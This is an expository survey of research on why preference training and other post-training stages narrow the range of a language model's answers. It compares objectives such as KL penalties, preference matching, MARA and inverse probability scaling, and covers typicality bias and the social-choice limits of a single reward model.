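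$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0, \qquad\text{with the solution}\qquad R(\pi) = -\log\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The constants do not affect which policy is best. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the entropy, so the objective is the reward plus the entropy with a weight of exactly 1. This is SPL with α = 1 and β = 0. Its best policy gives A 60% whether the reference policy is even or gives A 1%.

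Without a reference policy, however, only the reward model discourages nonsense. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens (words or parts of words), so about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens are possible. If a million of them make sense, nonsense strings outnumber them by a factor of 10⁴¹. For the sensible strings to get even half of the total probability, their rewards would have to be about 94 higher than those of the nonsense strings. A difference of 4.6 already corresponds to a 99% preference, so comparisons between sensible responses don't train the reward model to produce a gap of 94.

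The experiments confirmed the problem. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344 with preference matching, compared with about 7 with the usual KL penalty. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model's text is, and high values usually mean poor text. Xiao and colleagues therefore proposed a conditional version, which uses the new term where the reference probability is above a threshold and the KL penalty elsewhere. In theory, this restores the correct proportions among responses above the threshold.

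They trained the reward model on HH-RLHF and measured the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's on pairs of sampled responses. The divergence fell 29% with Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, and 41% with OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68. These two reductions come from different values of β. At the β used for the Llama figure, the largest reduction for OPT was 24%.

Even Llama's improved divergence of 1.57 shows a poor match between the policy and the reward model's preferences. A policy that always gave a response the reward model preferred only 21% of the time would have the same divergence. The measure also compares the policy with a reward model, and the researchers did not check the resulting proportions against people's choices.

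The conditional method also had side effects. In the Llama setting above, the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Although the method matched preferences more closely, the policy's entropy was lower than with the KL penalty in all 18 settings that Xiao and colleagues report across the two models. They suggest that the policy may concentrate on text above the threshold.

### Equal shares for every good response

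GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), makes all sufficiently good responses equally likely. A developer chooses a reward threshold. In each batch, the program selects as the anchor $z$ the response above the threshold that is most likely under the reference policy. Responses below the threshold keep their rewards, and each response $y$ above it receives

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big).$$

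Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, so every response above the threshold gets the same probability. The change in reward can be small. If two correct answers have reference probabilities of 99% and 1% and β is 0.1, the rarer one gets a bonus of 0.46.

In the simplest test, a language model had to output 1 or 2 and received a reward of 1 for either number. With the usual penalty, all but one run ended up outputting a single number, usually the one that was more likely at the start. With MARA, many runs learned to output both numbers almost equally often.

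The chat test was closer to ordinary preference training. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with one reward model and used a second reward model to score Qwen's answers to creative prompts. GRPO and RLOO are standard algorithms that compare several responses to the same prompt.

| Model | Reward | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
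| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA with a reverse penalty | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA with a forward penalty | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA raised the reward, but semantic diversity, or how much the answers differ in meaning, did not recover. With the forward penalty, the model gave 0.7 more distinct answers than with RLOO, about twice the standard error of the difference. The gain with the reverse penalty was well within the standard error. No people judged the responses.

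GX-Chen and colleagues also tested MARA on drug design, where a program calculates the reward from how well a molecule is predicted to bind and how easily chemists could make it. MARA found 4% to 12% more good molecules than the standard algorithm. But in one of four comparisons, MARA's good molecules fell into significantly fewer structural groups, 59 instead of 67.

MARA gains variety but loses the KL penalty's protection against errors in the reward model. If the reward model wrongly scores a strange response above the threshold, MARA gives that response a larger bonus the less likely it is under the reference policy. The threshold also removes differences in support between the responses above it. If A and B are both above it, each gets 50%, even if 90% of people preferred A.

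### Rewards divided by probability

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace narrowing to the way ordinary training reaches its target. They analyse a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes with no KL penalty. If $z_i$ is the score that determines the probability $p_i$ of outcome $i$, training changes it at the rate

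$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. An outcome that the policy already favours gets a larger update simply because it appears more often.

Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 20% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0. According to this equation, by the time wrong answers have fallen to about 1%, the first correct answer has reached about 81% and the second about 18%. Training has turned a 60–40 split between the correct answers into roughly 82–18, even though the objective does not favour either.

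Sinha and colleagues write that this result holds regardless of KL regularisation, but their proof covers an objective without it. With a KL penalty, the best policy keeps the two correct answers at their reference odds of 60 to 40. Training might still drift from those odds before it reaches the optimum. This may help explain why some runs in GX-Chen and colleagues' number task settled on a single number, even though the KL-penalised optimum would have preserved the starting odds between 1 and 2.

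The proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. The equation becomes

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i\sum_k r_k,$$

which is zero when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In practice, the program estimates the probability from a group of samples. If 12 of 16 samples give one correct answer and 4 give another, it divides the first reward by 0.75 and the second by 0.25. Each sample of the rarer answer then earns 4 instead of 1, and each sample of the common one earns 1.33.

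Sinha and colleagues tested inverse probability scaling on grids with several equally good destinations. On the two-dimensional grid, GRPO and FlowRL, which is designed to match a distribution, put most of their probability on one destination, even with an entropy bonus. Inverse probability scaling covered all the destinations and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On the four-dimensional grid, the reduction was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. Sinha and colleagues also report less collapse, with no loss of performance, on molecule design and on reasoning problems with several valid answers. None of the tests used human preferences.

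Using the method with a learned reward would take further work. Bradley–Terry rewards have an arbitrary zero point, but the method's proportions depend on it. Rewards of 0.41 and 0 would give A 100% of the probability, and adding 10 to both would reduce that to 51%. Using the exponential of the reward avoids this problem and gives A the correct 60%. A developer would also have to decide which responses count as the same outcome. Long responses are almost never identical, so if each counted as a separate outcome, all would have the same estimated probability and the scaling would change nothing.

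### Training towards a distribution

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) argues that the reverse KL divergence reduces variety in reasoning tasks because it reinforces the first high-reward solution training finds. Its method, distribution-matching policy optimisation, is meant to keep several solutions. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) also argues that replacing the reverse KL penalty with other divergences can protect variety when a program checks the answers.

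The direction of a divergence can affect how training proceeds even when it does not change the target, so these proposals need not contradict GX-Chen and colleagues. Suppose the target gives A and B half each, but the policy gives B only once in a million samples. The reverse divergence from the target is 0.69, and the forward divergence is 6.2. If training adjusts the log-odds of B, the gradient that raises B's probability is about 0.00001 under the reverse divergence and 0.5 under the forward one. A policy that has nearly lost a good response can therefore recover it much faster with the forward divergence.

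The forward divergence, however, averages over samples from the target, which GX-Chen and colleagues note are intractable to draw. A practical substitute is to sample from the current policy, keep the high-reward responses and fine-tune on them. But these samples will also be missing any responses that the policy has stopped giving. And if the target gives A a probability of 98%, a better way of reaching the target only makes a narrow policy more certain.

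### The same prompt under each objective

The table applies the formulas to the 60–40 prompt. It lists A's share under the best policy, first with an even reference policy and then with one that gives A 1% of the time. The table omits distribution matching because its result depends on the target the developer chooses.

| Objective | Even reference | 1% reference | Basis of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
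| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 98% | 37% | Standard method |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 60% | 1.5% | Human preferences, as the baseline in Xiao and colleagues' tests |
| SPL, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 88% | 43% | Human preferences for chat, checkable answers for mathematics |
| SPL, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 60% | 49% | As above |
| Preference matching | 60% | 60% | Human preferences, through a reward model |
| MARA, both responses above the threshold | 50% | 50% | Checkable numbers, calculated rewards for molecules, a reward model for chat |
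| Inverse probability scaling of $e^r$ | 60% | 60% | Calculated rewards and checkable answers only |

The objectives that give A exactly 60% in both columns have the weakest practical support. Pure preference matching produced unreadable text with one of the two models, and nobody has shown that inverse probability scaling works with rewards learned from people. SPL has the best evidence from human comparisons, but its output deteriorated as α approached the value that would reproduce people's shares. Researchers could test an objective directly by asking a large group of people to compare the same few responses, training a policy on their answers and checking how often the policy gives each response.

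## Finding the training stage at which a language model loses variety

Preference training is one of several steps that turn a pre-trained language model, the base model, into a chat model. It follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers and often precedes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. If the finished model keeps telling the same joke, any of these steps could be the cause, and the remedy depends on which one it was. For example, a stronger KL penalty cannot restore variety that SFT has already removed.

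### How to compare the stages

The basic method is to save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each stage and sample the same number of answers to the same prompts from every checkpoint. The decoding settings, which control how a program turns the model's probabilities into text, must also stay fixed. One such setting, the temperature $T$, raises the odds between two possible next words to the power $1/T$, so odds of 3 to 1 become about 6 to 1 at a temperature of 0.6. If researchers sampled the base model at 1 and the finished model at 0.6, they would blame training for some of the loss of variety that the lower temperature caused.

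*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of this kind. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), RLHF reduced variety on a summarisation task, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts, on several measures of wording and meaning. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference on instruction following, so even this early evidence did not support a general rule that RLHF makes models uniform.

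### Three training paths from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss through Olmo 3, a model family whose developers release a checkpoint after every stage. The 13 checkpoints they tested have 7 billion parameters each and descend from one base model by three paths:

- The Think path starts with SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards follow.
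- The Instruct path has the same three stages, but its SFT examples come from more sources and contain no written-out reasoning.
- The RL-Zero path skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, on 15 tasks ranging from summaries and mathematics to stories and contested questions. They removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring, so the results cover only final answers. The table shows how each stage changed the average distance in meaning between answers, in percentage points, with the base model's value set to 100%.

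| Path | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that narrow SFT data causes a steep early loss of variety, while broader data shifts the sharpest drop to DPO. Their averages only partly support this. DPO removed far more variety on the Instruct path than on the Think path, where it removed only about 11% of what was left. But on the Instruct path, SFT still caused a larger absolute loss than DPO. As a share of the variety present when each stage began, the two losses were about equal, at 38% for SFT and 37% for DPO.

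Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, and raised variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. SFT therefore caused most of the loss on the Think path but reversed part of it on the Instruct path, which suggests that the examples matter more than the training method.

The study does not establish that the number of sources was the reason, because the SFT data also differed in format and content and the two models had different starting points. A direct test would fine-tune the same base model twice, once on examples from two teachers and once on the same number of examples, in the same format, from ten. The results also come from a single model family at one size.

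The averages hide large differences between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the last stage of the Instruct path removed 37% of the base model's variety. DPO on the Think path slightly increased variety on three mathematics and coding tasks. A developer therefore needs to run the comparison on the tasks that matter to users.

The choice of measure could reverse the conclusion about whether training reduced variety. On a story-writing task, variety of wording, measured by counting distinct phrases, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

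### Why fine-tuning can narrow or widen a model

SFT trains a model to imitate its examples, so the variety it aims at is the variety of those examples. Skobelev and colleagues measured how close models come to this target. They compared the probability that two independent answers from the model coincide with the same probability for the people it should imitate:

$$R = \frac{\sum_y q(y)^2}{\sum_y p(y)^2},$$

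where $q$ is the model's distribution over answers and $p$ is the people's. If people split 60–40 between two answers, two of them agree with a probability of 0.52. A model that splits 98–2 agrees with itself with a probability of 0.96, so $R$ is about 1.8 and the model is too uniform. If people split 98–2 and the model 60–40, $R$ is 0.54 and the model is too varied.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on three large opinion surveys. Before further training, three of the four were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough SFT on people's survey answers, all four had ratios close to 1. For answers that need not match exactly, the researchers measured how similar the answers were instead of whether they coincided. On programs that people had written to solve coding tasks, the models' ratios started between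 0.74 and 1.64, and fine-tuning moved both the low and the high ratios towards 1.

By the theory behind this result, the two probabilities of agreement differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$, so a divergence of 0.01 limits the difference to 0.1. More examples from the target population should therefore correct the variety, as long as they keep reducing the divergence.

A model trained on few examples can be too uniform even when its errors cancel out across training runs. Suppose people split 50–50 between two answers, and half the training runs produce a 60–40 model while the other half produce a 40–60 model. The average over runs is right, but two answers sampled from the same model match with probability 0.52 instead of 0.5. But if the starting model spreads its answers more widely than people do, a little fine-tuning may leave it too varied.

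A ratio of 1 does not mean that the model gives the same answers as people in the same proportions. If people split 60–40 between two answers and the model splits 40–60, $R$ is still exactly 1. The experiments also end with SFT, so they do not show whether the restored variety would last through a later round of preference training.

### A narrow default and a lost ability

A model that always gives the same answer to a prompt may still be able to give others. In the NoveltyBench tests, models that repeated themselves across independent samples gave varied answers when asked for something different within one conversation. Comparing checkpoints with plain prompts therefore measures only the variety of each model's default answers and can't show whether a checkpoint has lost the ability to give others.

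Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer measured both in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026). Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as one that favours individual choice and one that favours the group. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, and for each dimension the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model towards each side. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They excluded some questions on every dimension from training, including all those about work and family.

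Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. As training continued, they also became less likely to follow a prompt that described the other side's principle and told them to follow it. The same happened with DPO and RLHF, and more severely with a weaker KL penalty. The models could argue for the other side in their own words for longer than they could pick its option from a list, but their ability to argue for it declined too.

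The researchers then asked the models which of the two options expressed a given principle. On most of the questions where steering failed, the models also failed to recognise the right option, so refusal to follow the instruction explains only a small share of the failures. Training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost steerability and mostly left the default unchanged. Developers may therefore be able to keep a consistent default without losing steerability.

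Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained on one-sided data and do not claim that released models lose this much variety, but their result shows that a developer should test each checkpoint twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a request for the missing alternative. If the request produces the alternative, a change of prompt or a small amount of training may be enough to restore it. If the request fails, later preference training will also have trouble restoring it, because people can only compare answers the model still gives.

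Karouzos and colleagues also tried to recover hidden variety by making the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning, in case the reasoning was leading every attempt to the same answer. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on geometry problems, but the answers became hardly more varied on any task.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

The labels used in preference training may themselves favour uniform answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters systematically prefer familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They draw on psychological research which suggests that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed statements to be truer. As a measure of how typical an answer is, they use its log-probability under the base model, and they write the reward that training learns from raters as

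$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that does not affect the result.) With this reward, the best KL-penalised policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the reference policy is three times as likely to produce the more familiar one. Without the raters' bias toward familiar text, preference training would keep these odds at 3 to 1. With the bias, if α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the odds become 9 to 1. A reward model that predicted the ratings perfectly would not prevent this, because the ratings are biased.

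To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful. α was 0.57 (standard error 0.07) with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other was rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

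This is good evidence that typical answers get better ratings, but weaker evidence that raters are biased toward them. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more typical. To isolate the bias, researchers could ask raters to compare answers that independent judges had scored as equal in everything except familiarity.

The estimate of α also can't be inserted directly into the formula, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, the exponent is then 1.06, whereas inserting 0.57 directly would give 6.7. The bias could still strongly affect which kind of answer the policy gives. If the reference policy tells familiar and unusual jokes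 equally often, and the familiar ones are one standard deviation more typical per token, the best policy at this β would tell familiar jokes about 97% of the time.

On the Think path of Olmo 3, most of the variety had disappeared by the end of SFT, before the model was trained on any preference pairs. Typicality bias in preference labels cannot explain that loss. *Verbalized Sampling* therefore overstates the case when it calls this bias the fundamental cause of mode collapse, though the bias may well add to the loss during preference training.

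### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The paper's remedy needs no training. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of asking for one joke. This should work because a model that always gives the most typical response to a prompt will give the most typical list of jokes, which contains several different ones.

The researchers tested this on poems, stories and jokes with models from several companies. The table gives their automatic score for variety in meaning, from 0 to 100, averaged across models. The numbers in brackets are people's ratings of how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

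| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 (1.90) | 22.2 (2.74) | 30.0 (1.83) |
| A list of answers | 18.3 (2.07) | 29.6 (2.76) | 58.8 (2.93) |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 (2.39) | 34.7 (3.06) | 62.5 (3.01) |

Asking for a plain list accounts for 59% to 89% of the improvement in the automatic score. People's ratings agree for jokes, but for poems and stories, people saw little difference until the prompt also asked for probabilities.

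*Verbalized Sampling* also compares training stages of the Tulu 3 models, which start from a Llama 3.1 base model with 70 billion parameters. When asked for one answer at a time, the model's variety score fell from 22.5 before post-training to 5.3 after DPO. With the prompt that requests probabilities, the model scored about 15 after DPO. This prompt recovered a little over half of the loss, so the model could still produce that part of the variety.

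*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later found that asking for probabilities along with the answers generally had no advantage over a plain request for many answers. It asked models for 50 answers to each of NoveltyBench's hand-written questions, then scored each set by adding up the quality of its distinct answers and dividing by the highest possible total. A plain request to list all possible answers scored 10.0% with Llama 8B and 11.0% with GPT-4o. When the request also asked for probabilities, the scores were 9.2% and 8.7%, and the prompt from *Verbalized Sampling* did no better than this second request. On simple questions with a fixed set of correct answers, asking for probabilities raised Llama's score slightly, from 88.6% to 89.8%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 89.8% to 84.3%.

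These results are about the remedy and don't show whether raters prefer familiar text. The two papers also used different tasks, and the extra request may help with long poems more than with short answers. For now, asking for a list is the better-supported part of the advice.

Asking for a list of answers increases variety but lowers quality. Liu and colleagues measured both effects with 18 open models on questions from real conversations. For a model picked at random, the number of distinct answers out of 50 rose from 14 with separate requests to 28 with a list, while the average quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.7. Answers later in a list tended to be worse.

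Prompting also seems unable to recover some of the lost variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that resets selected layers of a post-trained model to their pre-trained weights. When both were prompted for probabilities, the restored models gave more varied answers than the unmodified ones in all three model families tested.

### Were the lost answers bad ones?

Some of a base model's variety comes from wrong sums, broken code and stories that drift off the subject, which developers want training to remove. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) presents the apparent collapse in variety as just quality control.

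Suppose a base model gives good answer A 30% of the time, good answer B 20% of the time, and each of 50 different bad answers 1% of the time. Its effective number of answers is about 20. If training only removes the bad answers, A and B end up at 60% and 40%, and the effective number falls to 2.0. If training also concentrates on A until the split is 98–2, it falls to 1.1. Nearly all of the drop comes from removing the bad answers, but only the concentration on A hurts a user who would have preferred B.

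Filtering alone would therefore leave the good answers in the same proportions to one another as in the base model. Karouzos and colleagues tested a rougher version of this prediction on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured variety among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones, and calculated how much of the overall drop remained among the correct ones. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% of the drop remained. On mathematics problems it was 57% to 64%, on the coding test MBPP 38%, and on another coding test, HumanEval, less than 10%. Filtering thus explains most of the loss in code but little of it in instruction following.

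The HumanEval figure may be too low, because text-based measures can miss differences in how programs work. The paper also compares the structure of correct programs, but the Think model's score of 0.53 comes from HumanEval, while the base and RL-Zero models' score of 0.89 comes from MBPP. Because the tests differ, the gap between these scores does not measure how much structural variety training removed.

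Comparing two models with equal accuracy avoids the problem of filtering more directly. On algebra problems, the Think model without its written-out reasoning and an RL-Zero model both answered about 49% correctly, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers as the final one raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15% and the Think model's by 7%. Because the two models made about the same number of mistakes, these differences cannot be explained by training having removed more bad answers from one model than from the other.

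A narrowed model can also be more useful because more of its samples are good. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Shypula and colleagues (2025), who found that preference-tuned models have more variety among their high-quality outputs. This can happen even when training has made the model favor one good answer more heavily over the others. On a hard prompt, a base model might give good answer A 3% of the time, good answer B 2% of the time, and bad answers otherwise. Sixteen samples would then contain 0.7 distinct good answers on average, compared with 1.3 from a trained model that gives A 98% of the time and B 2%. The trained model is more useful to someone who draws 16 samples, even though training has shifted the odds of A over B from 3:2 to 49:1.

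Prompts with no bad answers offer another way to separate the two effects. When asked to name a US state, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet gave most of their answers from a few states. All 50 states are correct, so quality control cannot explain this concentration. *Verbalized Sampling* compared the answers with how often each state appears in a large collection of web pages, and both models' answers were far more concentrated than the mentions in the web text. Without the same test on their base models, we cannot tell whether training caused the difference.

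The question is hardest to settle for stories because no program can check whether a story is correct. In the Olmo 3 tests, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while a language model acting as judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Either filtering or collapse could explain these figures. To tell them apart, researchers could ask people to rate stories without knowing which model wrote them, keep the base model's stories that score as well as the finished model's, and compare the variety in an equal number of stories from each. If the base model's good stories are still more varied, training has removed stories that people would have liked.

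## Collecting and combining preferences from people who disagree

People can disagree about whether training has removed a good answer. A policy may suit only some of its users because the responses that raters compared never included what the others wanted. This can happen even when the comparisons did include those responses, because developers usually fit one reward model to all raters' preferences.

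### Candidates that share the same values

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model almost always writes secular replies, raters will usually be comparing two secular replies, and their choices won't show which of them would have preferred a religious one.

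To see how common the problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked a favourite among four responses to each. Two responses represented opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was Llama 3.3 70B's default answer. Most prompts concerned one of two dimensions derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (individual autonomy).

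The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to judge where each answer fell. In every country, people's average scores centred on the balanced position, but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of traditional or secular and survival-oriented or self-expressive values. In English, the models' scores fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people's scores lay in the range the models covered. The models leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

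The 41% is a rough figure. If the prompts were evenly divided, each person's score is based on about seven choices per dimension, so part of the spread among people is due to chance. A model's score, by contrast, averages over all the prompts. The main analysis also leaves out cases where people chose the default Llama answer.

A more direct measure is how often a set of four responses, the usual maximum in preference collection, contains at least one of a given kind. When a model wrote the four independently, the set included a traditional response 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time, averaged across models. Drawing more samples would be inefficient, because the 15% rate implies that only about one response in 25 is traditional, and a set would need at least 23 responses to include one 60% of the time. Raising the temperature did not reliably widen the range of values.

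Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write all four responses at once and make them represent diverse values, without naming the values. Each response then depends on the others, so one secular reply makes a second less likely. This negatively correlated sampling raised the two rates to 60% and 53%. The method resembles the request for a list of jokes described earlier, but it is used before anyone gives feedback. The drop in quality that others found with lists may therefore also affect the candidates.

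The next experiment tested whether contrasting candidate responses change what a model can learn from training. The researchers took prompts from PRISM, a public preference dataset with demographically balanced raters, and paired them with three sets of candidates: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and contrasting responses from Llama alone. GPT-4o acted as the rater and always chose the response closer to one value, such as tradition. The researchers then fine-tuned two Llama models on these choices with SFT, DPO and GRPO.

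Models fine-tuned on independently sampled candidates, even from 21 models, beat the originals about as often as expected by chance, while those fine-tuned on contrasting candidates won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Contrasting candidates also improved training towards secular and self-expressive values, which the models already favoured, because a rater can express a preference for a value only when the candidates differ in it. The same GPT-4o judge supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment shows that such preferences become learnable, but not whether people who hold them would like the trained models.

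The researchers also collected a new dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, people chose among three contrasting responses and a default one. At least ten people compared the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about the same responses.

### How one reward merges the answers

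Suppose the comparisons do include what everyone wants. The reward model still sees only the prompt and the responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. They prove that a single reward fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda count,

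$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} p(a \succ b),$$

where $m$ is the number of responses and $p(a \succ b)$ is the share of answers that favour $a$ over $b$. It is the average rate at which a response wins. The name comes from a voting rule under which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it.

The result follows from the Bradley–Terry loss. If raters see every pair equally often, the loss is lowest when each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed one:

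$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a \succ b).$$

The left side grows with $r(a)$, so the response with the higher average win rate gets the higher reward.

This count does not measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose 60 people value response A at 1 and response B at 1.1, while 40 people value A at 10 and B at 0. If everyone picks the response they value more, B wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. With a small β, the policy then gives B almost every time, even though the average value is 4.6 for A and 0.66 for B.

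A better way of fitting the reward would not help. If the 40 people valued A at 0.1 instead of 10, they would give the same answers, but B would have the higher average, 0.66 compared with 0.64. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. They also show that the single reward gets the order right when the hidden differences act like random errors that are independent and have the same distribution for every response.

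Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but does much more harm to the students who need the grant to afford college.

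With three or more responses, Borda counting can give the highest reward to one response even when a majority prefers another. Suppose 60 people rank A first, B second and C third, while 40 rank B first, C second and A third. A gets 60% of the votes against both B and C, so its average is 60%. B gets 100% against C and 40% against A, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest reward. Without C, A would have won, so adding a response that nobody ranks first can change which of the other two gets the higher reward.

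The 60 people could restore A to first place by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%. Raters who know how their answers will be used have a reason to misreport their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that no preference objective is neutral, since each one implies a rule for making collective decisions.

### What inconsistent answers reveal

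In the earlier example of a risky and a safe policy, the randomness in people's choices showed how strongly they felt. If everyone in the 60–40 example chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the 60 people would pick B only 52% of the time, while the 40 would almost always pick A, so A would win 68% of all comparisons. B would win overall only if the 60 people picked it more than five times in six.

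Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much of the average value this information can save. They assume that each person assigns every response a value $u$ between 0 and 1 and prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(k(u_a - u_b))$, where $k$ measures how consistently people choose. (The paper writes β for $k$, which has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value of the policy it produces, in the worst case. If each person answers one query, no method can guarantee a distortion below

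$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible responses. For a single reward without a KL constraint, the researchers prove an upper bound equal to the square of this number.

| $k$ | How often a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for a single reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
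| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

An example with $k = 5$ shows why some loss is unavoidable. A fifth of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Every response, including the special one, wins 50% of its comparisons, so the answers do not reveal which one is special. Yet its average value is 0.2, while the others average 0.08. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates the underlying problem for two responses, where choice probabilities cannot reliably reveal which has the higher average value unless they are a linear function of the difference in value.

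A single reward model can do much worse under a KL constraint, because people may have compared the responses the policy can give mainly with one it can't. Suppose 97% of people value response X at 0.2, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while 3% value Y at 1 and the other two at 0. With $k = 5$, X beats Z in 3.2% of comparisons and Y beats Z in 3.6%. If nearly all comparisons involve Z, the reward model ranks Y above X. A policy that must stay close to a reference policy that gives only X and Y then shifts to Y, which has an average value of 0.03, compared with 0.19 for X. If people had compared X with Y directly, 71% of answers would have favoured X. No single reward can fit all three win rates. As *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out, a family of models that can fit each individual's preferences may not be able to fit the population's.

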